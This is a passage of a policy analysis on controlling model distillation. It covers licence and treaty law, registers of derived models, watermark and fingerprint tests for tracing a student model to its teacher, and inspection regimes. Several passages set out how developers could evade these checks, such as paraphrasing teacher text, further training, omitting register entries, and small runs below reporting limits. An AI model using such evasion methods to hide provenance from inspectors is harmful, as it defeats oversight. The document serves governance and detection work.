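Moonshot did not want to sue Cursor, but an owner that did want to sue would find the law uncertain, at least in the United States. A licence has force only if the owner could otherwise forbid what it permits. Copyright gives owners of ordinary software that power, but Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, doubt that it does so for AI models. They argue that a court could treat weights as purely functional, which would put them outside copyright.

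Copyright in a model's answers is weaker still. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington held that US copyright requires a human author. The applicant had named a machine as the only author of an image, so the court did not decide how much human involvement is enough. Answers that a distiller's software collects by the million would have very little human involvement. AI companies also tend to disclaim ownership of outputs, as Google does for Gemma, or assign it to the user.

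The owner could still rely on contract, which does not need copyright, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If one company accepts the Gemma terms and posts 4 billion tokens of Gemma's output online, a second company could train a student model on them. The first company had no duty to attach conditions to the tokens, because outputs are not derivatives under the terms. The second company's student fits Google's definition of a derivative, but that company never dealt with Google. The terms are written to bind anyone who uses a derivative, though a court might well question whether a company can accept Google's contract just by using its own model.

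A customer who clicked "I agree" still has defences. Henderson and Lemley explain that courts in some parts of the United States refuse to enforce a contract term that forbids copying what copyright law leaves free to copy. Bans on building competing models are easier to challenge than bans on harmful uses, because a court may also find that they unlawfully restrain competition. Henderson and Lemley expect the federal laws against hacking and breaking digital locks to give model owners little help.

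Trade-secret law may be more useful. *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, a 2026 commentary by legallayer, argues that this law focuses on how a developer obtained the outputs. It would therefore be promising against campaigns run through fraudulent accounts, but much harder to use against someone who had innocently found the answers on a public website.

As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no AI company that had sued for damages or an injunction under these terms. Companies had only suspended accounts. Henderson and Lemley think the likely reason is that the legal case is weak, since the companies can afford lawyers. Companies may also have held back because many distillers are abroad, and a company that trained its own models on other people's writing without permission may not want a judge to consider who is allowed to learn from whom. The lack of lawsuits is therefore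 only modest evidence that the terms would fail in court.

In August 2024 a public authority, San Francisco's city attorney, sued the operators of websites that used altered open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The licences of many image models prohibit such images, but the city relied on state law.

### Putting the terms into national law

A consortium of governments could avoid much of this uncertainty. Its treaty could require each member to outlaw certain kinds of training done without the consortium's permission, wherever the developer got the weights or the text. Such a law would not depend on copyright or a contract, so it would bind the second company in the Gemma case. Henderson and Lemley similarly want legislators, not companies, to define harmful uses. They would be less likely to support a statutory ban on learning from a model's outputs, because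 they think private bans on this already hinder competition and honest research. A consortium would have to argue that the danger justified the harm to competition and research.

National law can also strengthen a licence. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires large providers of generative AI to make their output identifiable. If a provider licenses its system, the contract must require the licensee to preserve the system's ability to do this. A provider that learns a licensee has removed that ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The licensee's duty to stop comes from the statute, so it does not depend on whether a court would enforce the contract. A treaty could require the same arrangement for the consortium's use restrictions.

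None of this would bind developers in states that stayed out of the treaty. Members could forbid the sale of models that broke the rules, but weights are easy to move across borders.

### Conditions on outputs and a register of derived models

Google's terms require developers to pass conditions on with a derived model. A consortium would also have to attach conditions to large collections of answers, because such collections are sold. SenseTime, for example, bought records of Claude conversations from data vendors. The consortium could not sensibly do this for every paragraph someone pasted into an email, but any exemption for small collections would leave a gap, because Hu and colleagues improved a model's reasoning with about 920 examples.

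The consortium could adopt a rule like the one Meta set for Llama 2 and later abandoned, letting outsiders adapt its released models freely but forbidding them to train any other model on the outputs. Inspectors could then more easily recognise which family a derived model came from. Derived models would also keep the capacity of a model that the consortium had tested before release, although outsiders could still train them further. The hospital could fine-tune its X-ray reader under this rule, but it could not distil the result into a smaller model of another design for a portable scanner.

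A register would deal with cases like Composer 2 more directly. Developers would record which model they started from, which models generated their training data and how much training they added. According to Bot Mutiny, the House committees recommend something similar for the United States, with a standard for recording a model's provenance and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. Large companies can probably manage the paperwork, since DoorDash was able to count the Chinese model families that had each cost it at least $5,000 to run.

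Inspectors could also use the register to add up successive modifications. Three companies that each added 30% to a model's compute in turn would escape the EU's one-third test, but inspectors could calculate the total from their entries. A developer hiding a distilled model would leave it out of the register or lie about its teacher. Registration would still help a little, because prosecutors could charge the developer over the false or missing entry without showing that the model was dangerous.

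### Permitted uses by tier

Existing licences set different terms for different licensees, mostly according to commercial size. Meta measures size by number of users, and Moonshot by users and revenue. A consortium would have more reason to set terms according to the risk of each use. It might let anyone fine-tune a released model for a narrow task, require registration for general-purpose adaptations, and let only developers it had vetted train on its strongest models' answers.

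Sequoia Capital proposes a commercial version of the last tier, in which American AI companies would sell training rights to verified firms in the West and allied countries. The rights would cover defined abilities, exclude the most sensitive biological and cyber skills, and apply to models some way behind the newest. The seller would meter and audit their use. Sequoia is a venture capital firm, and the kind of start-ups it invests in would gain from such a market. It still seems right that developers who cannot lawfully learn from a frontier model will look for an indirect route. Thinking Machines found a legal one through Moonshot.

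Ordinary prices would do little to limit the use of these rights. In July, Moonshot and most of the other companies hosting K3 charged $15 per million tokens of output, so the 4 billion tokens in the distilled example would cost $60,000. To limit distillation, a consortium would have to charge far more for training than for ordinary use. Buyers would then have a reason to pass off training as ordinary use, so the audits would matter more than the price.

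### Withdrawing access

A consortium could demand that a developer delete published weights, as Google does when it ends a Gemma agreement, but it would have no good way to check that the developer had done so. Google also reserves the right to restrict use of Gemma remotely, but it can't restrict a copy on a computer that never connects to Google.

The consortium's main leverage over outside developers would be access to its future models. Sequoia observes that a company can keep running a downloaded model indefinitely but falls behind if the supplier stops releasing better ones. A developer who wanted the consortium's later models would therefore have a reason to obey the rules on the current one. The threat of losing access would matter less to a developer who needed only the current model, such as someone planning a single attack.

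Withdrawal also hurts customers who did nothing wrong. DoorDash told the House committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one built into a larger system might take up to six months. A rule like California's, which allows 96 hours to revoke a licence, could shut down a business because its supplier had broken the terms. A consortium could give such customers a longer deadline when the model itself was not dangerous.

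States that joined a consortium would also be wary of this power. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) advises against relying on models for defence or critical infrastructure if someone else can revoke legal access. It gives Llama's ban on most military uses as an example of a restriction on supposedly open models. Members would probably want guaranteed access, which would make it hard to punish a member that sheltered distillers.

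The blueprint, published through Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership of countries other than the United States and China. The founding members would decide the release policy, and could license the models, run them centrally for members, publish the weights or combine these approaches. Abecassis and colleagues assume licensing for illustration, and suggest that members might share the rights equally or in proportion to their contributions. They want companies in member states to specialise in post-training and applications, so fine-tuning by outside developers is one of the partnership's intended benefits.

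They can leave the policy open because their partnership would have no exclusive rights. It would compete with American and Chinese companies, and anyone could lawfully build a model as capable as its own. An outside developer who distilled one of its models without permission would only have broken a licence. If a treaty instead gave a consortium a monopoly on frontier models, the same developer might also have infringed that monopoly. The founders would therefore have to agree on which derived models were lawful before they released anything.

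## Tests that trace a model to its source

If a developer hides which teacher model it used and leaves no clue like the model name in Cursor's software, inspectors have to look for evidence in the model itself. Most available tests give a probability rather than a clear yes or no.

### Resemblance and chance

Language models resemble one another even when they have no common source, because developers train them on much the same web pages for much the same tasks. An inspector therefore needs to know how close a match unrelated models would produce. The usual approach is to calculate a similarity score for the suspect, and the same score for many comparisons that have no connection with the teacher. The result is a p-value:

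p = (1 + number of comparisons that score at least as high as the suspect) / (1 + number of comparisons)

If 3 of 999 comparisons score at least as high as the suspect, the p-value is 4/1,000, or 0.4%. A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a close match.

The inspector chooses a p-value cut-off in advance. A cut-off of 1% means wrongly accusing about one innocent developer in a hundred, or about ten if the inspector tests 1,000 innocent models. If the same batch also contained 20 distilled models and the test caught them all, about a third of the 30 accused developers would be innocent. The probability that an accused developer is guilty therefore depends on how common distillation is among the models tested, and a p-value of 1% does not mean that this probability is 99%.

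Testing a suspect model against several teachers raises the chance of a false match. If a consortium had ten models and used the 1% cut-off for each, a suspect derived from none of them would have almost a 10% chance of matching at least one. A cut-off of 0.1% per teacher would bring that back to about 1%, but it would also miss more models that do derive from a teacher. The stricter cut-off also requires more comparisons, because with only 50 the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%.

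### Watermarks that a student inherits

A provider can make its model's text easier to trace by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern in the choice of words. When the software picks each token, it replaces true randomness with numbers calculated from a secret key and the previous few tokens. To anyone without the key, these numbers look random.

In a common version called Gumbel-max, the software gives every possible next token a secret number R between 0 and 1. It then picks the token with the highest R^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. For example, three tokens might have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and secret numbers of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3. Their values are about 0.37, 0.59 and 0.000006, so the software picks the second token. Averaged over all possible keys, it still picks the three tokens 70%, 20% and 10% of the time.

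Someone with the key can recalculate the secret numbers and check whether the chosen tokens have unusually high ones. The standard test adds up −ln(1 − R) over the text, where R is each chosen token's secret number. Unmarked text averages 1 per token, while the token in the example contributes 2.3. Even a small excess in the average becomes convincing over hundreds of tokens. When one token is much more likely than the rest, the secret numbers rarely change the choice, so the watermark is weak in predictable text.

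A student model can inherit this pattern even if its developer does not know that the mark exists. The same preceding tokens always produce the same secret numbers, so the teacher favours the same words whenever that context recurs, and the student learns to favour them too.

With a single key, Gumbel-max watermarking makes a model give the same answer every time it gets the same prompt. *TextSeal*, a watermark that Sander, Chang and colleagues at Meta described in May 2026, restores some variety by switching at random between two keys. In 6,000 comparisons across five languages, people noticed no difference in quality between marked and unmarked text. The model's scores on 12 benchmarks also stayed about the same.

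To test whether a student inherits the mark, Sander and colleagues used DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter distilled model as the teacher. They kept 2,352 of its solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems after a quality check, then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The student's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 64.5% to 79.9%. A student of the unmarked teacher scored 75.5%, so the watermark had not spoiled the training data.

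The researchers then showed the student its own training solutions and recorded which token it thought most likely at each position. Its predictions favoured tokens with high secret numbers so consistently that the p-value was about 10^-110. This result is conclusive for this student, but it does not show how often the test would succeed with others. The test also requires the text the student was trained on. A provider may have that text in its logs, but would struggle to identify it if the developer had bought it from a reseller.

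### Making the mark easier to learn

*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, February 2026) describes a method for choosing watermarks that a student model is likely to learn, whereas a student picks up an ordinary watermark more or less by accident. At each step, a secret key and the two preceding tokens determine which half of the vocabulary is "green" and which is "red". An older method makes every green token more likely by the same amount. The new method uses a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student and mainly boosts green tokens to which the stand-in already assigns a reasonable probability, because training on those should most strengthen the student's preference for green.

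An unrelated model should pick green tokens half the time. If a suspect picks them a fraction g of the time in n different contexts, the p-value is at most

exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

With 10,000 contexts, a green share of 51% gives 0.14, which is weak evidence, while a share of 52% gives about 0.0003. The inspector therefore needs a lot of text to detect a faint mark.

In the most realistic trial, the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, the stand-in was a small Qwen model, and the students were small Llama models trained on the teacher's answers to GSM8K problems. Using only the students' outputs, the researchers detected 55% of 100 marked students without wrongly flagging any of 100 unmarked ones. The older method, with about the same effect on the teacher's accuracy, detected 24%. Even with no false positives among 100 unmarked students, the true false-positive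 rate could be as high as 3%, which is too high for screening thousands of models.

This method lowers answer quality much more than TextSeal does. At the strength used in that trial, 67% of the teacher's answers were correct. In the paper's examples, accuracy ranged from about 80% with a weak mark to about 40% with a strong one. Xu and colleagues suggest that a provider might mark answers only when it suspects distillation. This would protect most customers, but a customer whom the provider wrongly suspected would get worse answers without being told. If the provider blocked the request instead, the customer would know and could complain.

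### Detecting a watermark from outputs alone

In October, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, addressed the harder case in which the inspector has neither the suspect's weights nor its training text. The older outputs-only test counts favoured tokens, but only in contexts it has seen before. The new test works differently:

1. Choose a small, unmarked model as a probe. For any piece of text, calculate how training on it would shift the probe's weights.
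2. Do this for the suspect's answers, for the teacher's answers under the real key, and for the teacher's answers under 999 decoy keys that the provider has never used.
3. Remove the kinds of shift that unmarked models also produce, since these mostly reflect the subject and the format.
4. Rank the 1,000 keys by how closely the remaining shift matches the suspect's.

If the real key ranks ahead of all 999 decoy keys, p is 0.001. Using decoy keys takes less work than comparing the suspect with 999 models that were not trained on the teacher's answers, but the teacher still has to generate 512 answers under each key, about half a million in all. The provider can reuse these answers for every later suspect.

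The researchers trained 1,200 students from 24 starting models, ranging from 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters. The teacher was the same 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, marked with TextSeal. Each student then answered 1,900 mathematics problems. The table shows the share of students they detected, by the number of preceding tokens used to compute the secret numbers.

| Preceding tokens | New test, 1% cut-off | New test, 0.1% cut-off | Older test, 0.1% cut-off |
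|---|---|---|---|
| One | 86% | 79% | 29% |
| Two | 78% | 66% | 12% |
| Three | 65% | 45% | 1% |

At the best of these settings, an inspector who tested 20 distilled models and 1,000 innocent ones with the 0.1% cut-off would catch about 16 of the 20 and accuse one innocent developer. With the 1% cut-off, the inspector would catch 17 but accuse ten, so the stricter cut-off is clearly better here.

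Using only one preceding token makes the text less natural, however, because the same context often recurs within an answer and the key pushes the model towards the same word each time. Sander and colleagues used three preceding tokens in their distillation test, partly because longer contexts rarely repeat. A consortium would have to choose between more natural text and a more traceable mark.

Chang and colleagues found that most of the students their test missed had barely learned the task. They conclude that a developer can evade the test only by giving up the ability that made distillation worthwhile, which seems too strong. One 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model scored 87% on GSM8K after distillation, yet they detected only 24% of its copies using three preceding tokens and the strict cut-off, compared with 92% for the instruction-tuned model of the same size.

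The inspector also has to guess which subject the developer distilled. With one preceding token and the strict cut-off, the researchers detected 96% of a group of student models when they tested them on problems like those in their training data. They detected 3% of the same models when they tested them on simpler school mathematics, and none when they used programming or general chat. A negative result therefore means little unless the inspector has tested the right subject.

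Rewriting the teacher's text before training on it weakens the mark it leaves on the student, and so does training the student further. Chang and colleagues found that the mark could fade from a student's outputs but still be detectable to someone who had the student's weights and original training text. This is a good reason to give inspectors more than API access.

Google uses a watermark in Gemini, and Chang and colleagues report that Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026. A consortium would probably do the same. If it accused a state body on the evidence of a watermark, other governments would want to know that it had not seen the suspect model's answers and then chosen a key that matched them. It could reassure them by depositing its keys with a neutral body before selling any access.

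### Tests that need no mark

A watermark cannot help with text that a model generated before its owner began watermarking its output. Inspectors could instead check whether a suspect model predicts a particular teacher model's text unusually well. But some teachers' text is so predictable that almost any model predicts it well.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) partly solves this problem by comparing the suspect model with its own earlier version. For each possible teacher, the method measures how much better the suspect predicts that teacher's text than the earlier version did. Suppose the earlier version had a loss of 0.90 on teacher A's text and 0.60 on teacher B's, and the suspect has losses of 0.70 and 0.55. The suspect still predicts B's text better, but its loss fell by 0.20 on A's text and only 0.05 on B's, so A is the more likely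 source.

They tested this method on 19 small students they had trained, each with one of three teachers. It identified the right teacher from four candidates every time, even though the test used different problems from the training. Comparing raw losses, without the earlier version, never identified the right teacher when that teacher was GPT-OSS-120B or Qwen3-8B. From ten candidates, the method also identified R1 as the teacher of DeepSeek's six distilled models and of s1.1-32B, a university model trained on R1's text. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

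Picking a model's teacher from a list that includes it is easier than deciding whether the model was distilled at all. To decide whether a model was distilled, Rawat and colleagues require the leading candidate to beat the runner-up by a set margin on two different sets of problems. They detected 13 of their 19 students this way. These included all 12 whose teachers were reasoning models, but only one of the seven taught by Llama 3.3, which does not write out long reasoning.

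The margin also depends on which teachers the researchers used to set it. When they set it without a particular teacher's students and then left that teacher off the list, the test wrongly identified another model as the source in 5 of 19 cases. They detected six of the seven public models, and made no false accusations after removing R1 from the list. A consortium could reduce this problem by distilling its own models and using the results to set the margin.

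The test needs a suitable earlier version of the suspect model, as well as the suspect's token probabilities, which ordinary APIs do not return. It would work well for a student that an outside developer built on a public 8-billion-parameter model, because the original would still be available. It would be less useful against a developer who trained the whole model in secret.

Hiding a model's reasoning makes distillation less rewarding, but it may also make distillation harder to prove. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers in their test, without its reasoning, they never identified R1 as the teacher. A consortium would have its own models' full reasoning and could use it in the test. But if it showed customers only summaries, as Anthropic does, students would learn from those summaries, and the experiments did not include students trained that way.

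### Training models for comparison

In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, published in October, Chen and Du (2026) tested whether a suspect model had been distilled from a particular teacher by comparing it with two groups of models. They trained 50 models on the teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers that did not come from the teacher. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and all the other models started from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. For each of 500 questions, they measured how well every model predicted the teacher's reasoning, and whether the suspect looked more like the first group or the second.

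Given one distilled and one independent model, a test based on a single question would correctly identify the distilled one only about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding up the evidence from all 500 questions separated the two groups completely. At a 2% significance level, Chen and Du flagged every distilled model and no independent ones.

The result is encouraging, but the study is small and uses only one teacher model. It assumes that the inspector has questions from the suspect model's training data and that the suspect was trained in much the same way as the comparison models. Reaching a 0.1% cut-off would take 999 independent comparison models instead of 50, which would be expensive for large models.

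The choice of innocent models matters more. They were trained on reference answers, while the guilty models were trained on worked reasoning. The test might therefore implicate a developer who had lawfully trained on another model's reasoning, because the developer's model would resemble the guilty models more than the innocent ones. A test fit for treaty enforcement would need innocent models trained on reasoning from other sources.

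### Copies that have had more training

Fine-tuned copies are usually easier to trace than distilled students, which might not share any weights with their teachers. An outside developer who fine-tunes the consortium's released model starts with billions of its weights and changes most of them only slightly. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged. Models trained separately start from different random weights, so a detailed match between their final weights could not plausibly be a coincidence.

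*The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions two existing tests for tracing a model to its source. HuRef compares patterns in the weights that stay stable during further training, while REEF compares the internal activity of two networks. Both require access to the suspect model's internals. Inspectors can get this for a model that anyone can download, but a company that sells only API access would have to grant it to them.

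To be able to test a closed suspect model, an owner can plant a mark in its own model before releasing it. Sun and colleagues train a model to end its answers in one field, such as mathematics or medicine, with sentences that follow secret patterns of meaning, though their wording can vary. The owner then asks the suspect 100 ordinary questions in that field and counts the answers that match. Sun and colleagues estimate that an unmarked model would match by accident in at most 3% of its answers, and they require more than 22 matches before claiming ownership.

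The mark passed this test in all 57 combinations of model and condition, including further fine-tuning and compression, and no unmarked model passed by accident. A distilled student model also retained the mark, exceeding the threshold even when only 5% of its training data came from the marked field. However, the models had no more than 7 billion parameters and the tests included few unmarked ones, so the evidence for the low false-accusation rate comes mainly from the calculation.

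A consortium that published weights would need some mark of this kind. Ordinary watermarks come from the software that picks the tokens, so anyone running the weights on their own machine can leave them out. An outsider could then use the released model as a teacher and produce unmarked training data.

te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, put the watermark into the weights instead. In models that use only some of their parts for each token, they train a few secretly chosen parts to favour certain words. Across eight models, they correctly attributed 92.5% of marked texts with a 1% false-positive rate. This fell to 60–66% after further fine-tuning and to about 80% for text from distilled students. Accuracy on benchmarks dropped by only 0.4% on average, but the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict ordinary text, rose by 14%.

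These tests can link a copy to its original, but they do not measure how much training someone has added. An inspector could show that the model in the fine-tuning example came from the consortium's release and still not know whether the added training exceeded Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% threshold. To find out, the inspector would still need the developer's records.

### Mixed ancestry

Most of these experiments give each student one teacher. Real models often have several, some of which have learned from one another. Rawat and colleagues mention X-Coder, a programming model whose training data came from several reasoning models, including R1 and one of Alibaba's largest, with questions written by OpenAI's o3-mini. If one of the open models used in training Inkling had learned from Claude, Inkling might show traces of Claude even if Thinking Machines had never used Claude.

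Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, ran into this problem when they examined models of uncertain origin. Between its preview in November 2024 and its release in March 2025, Alibaba's QwQ-32B moved closer to R1 than to any other candidate. R1 came out between those dates, so Alibaba may well have trained on its text. The result for R1 itself was less clear. OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ preview both ranked near the top, which could mean that R1 learned from either one, or that o1 and the QwQ preview resemble each other. The researchers call these findings preliminary.

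A positive watermark test would show that a consortium's text had reached a model's training data, but not who had collected it or whether the developer knew. Web text is a possible innocent explanation, as it is for the OpenAI answers in V3's pre-training data. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, a small share of marked text left no detectable trace, so a few stray passages would probably not implicate a developer, but a large collection of the consortium's answers posted online by someone else could.

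A treaty's drafters would therefore have to decide what a positive test should prove. The watermark might be enough if the treaty banned every model trained on a consortium model's outputs, but inspectors would also need evidence of intent if it banned only deliberate distillation.

Mixed ancestry also makes it harder to find unrelated models for comparison. Rawat and colleagues paired teachers and students from different American companies because legal constraints limit distillation between them. They also included Qwen models, but could not rule out earlier distillation as confidently. The test will miss real distillation if the comparison models have already learned from the teacher, because their scores will be too high. It will also wrongly implicate developers with more typical data if the comparison models were trained on unusually little AI-written text. Decoy keys avoid this problem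 because no model can have learned from a key that nobody has used.

A low p-value can also be misleading when the difference is tiny. Rawat and colleagues found that o1 uses unusual characters more often than most models, and that models trained on its text learn to do the same. The effect was clear in four such models. It was smaller but still statistically significant in three of Google's Gemma 3 models, which the researchers had chosen as controls because they did not expect them to have learned from o1. The researchers treat the characters as a clue that needs other evidence to support it.

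### What inspectors could find inside

An inspector with access to the developer's records could answer many of the questions that outside tests leave open. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues requires the training code and data for any run above its reporting limit. The coalition's technical staff can also ask for the finished model and for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages. They examine sensitive data under supervision, and on-site inspectors may not take storage devices away. If the staff do not get enough access, they can refuse permission for the run.

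The student model's training data might contain text from each of its teachers. Its training code could reveal methods that leave no teacher text in the data, such as DeepSeek's use of Claude to grade answers. A watermark in Claude's prose might never reach a student trained on those grades, but a program that sent answers to Claude and collected the grades would be strong evidence that Claude was used.

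Checkpoints would also strengthen the statistical tests. They would give inspectors the version of the model from just before the suspected distillation, which Rawat and colleagues' method needs. If inspectors also had the training data, they could repeat the more sensitive test that Sander and colleagues used on their TextSeal student model.

Because a developer could hand over false records, the MIRI draft lets the coalition rerun declared computations to check them. Inspectors could start from one checkpoint, train on the declared data, and see whether they arrived at the next. If the developer had secretly added a teacher model's answers, the results should differ by more than the normal variation between runs. Koopmanschap and Barten found this kind of check in three of the eight proposals they reviewed. Four included cryptographic proofs of training, which aim to confirm what a developer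 ran without revealing all of it.

Scher and colleagues also propose having American and Chinese officials interview researchers and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. They designed these measures to enforce limits on research, but an employee might well know where a model's training data came from. The employee's testimony could be the best evidence of intent, which no test of the model can supply.

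All of this access depends on knowing that a training run exists, but the distillation step in the distilled example falls far below the MIRI draft's reporting limit. At the speed the MIRI team assumes, a single H100 chip could finish it in just over two days. The developer would not have to declare the teacher, save the checkpoints or show anyone the data. The draft provides for surprise inspections, but a small distillation run would not break its training limits, so inspectors would have no violation to look for.

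Searching for the hardware would not help much either. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored facilities within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the third to fail first as the amount of computing needed for dangerous training falls, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings and employ few people who might talk. When Epoch AI searched for the largest data centres, it located only 15% of the world's roughly 20 million leading AI chips. It could trace most of the chips to an owner, but not to a specific place. A distillation run on one chip needs no special facility, and the chip's owner might hold it legally.

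Lowering the reporting limit enough to cover such runs would also cover a great deal of ordinary research. A consortium's treaty could instead let inspectors demand the data and checkpoints behind a model of any size once an outside test, a witness or the consortium's customer records gave them good reason. An innocent developer who failed the test by chance would face an inspection instead of a ban. Developers would have to keep their training records for this to work, and inspectors would still miss small models that outsiders had never been able to test.
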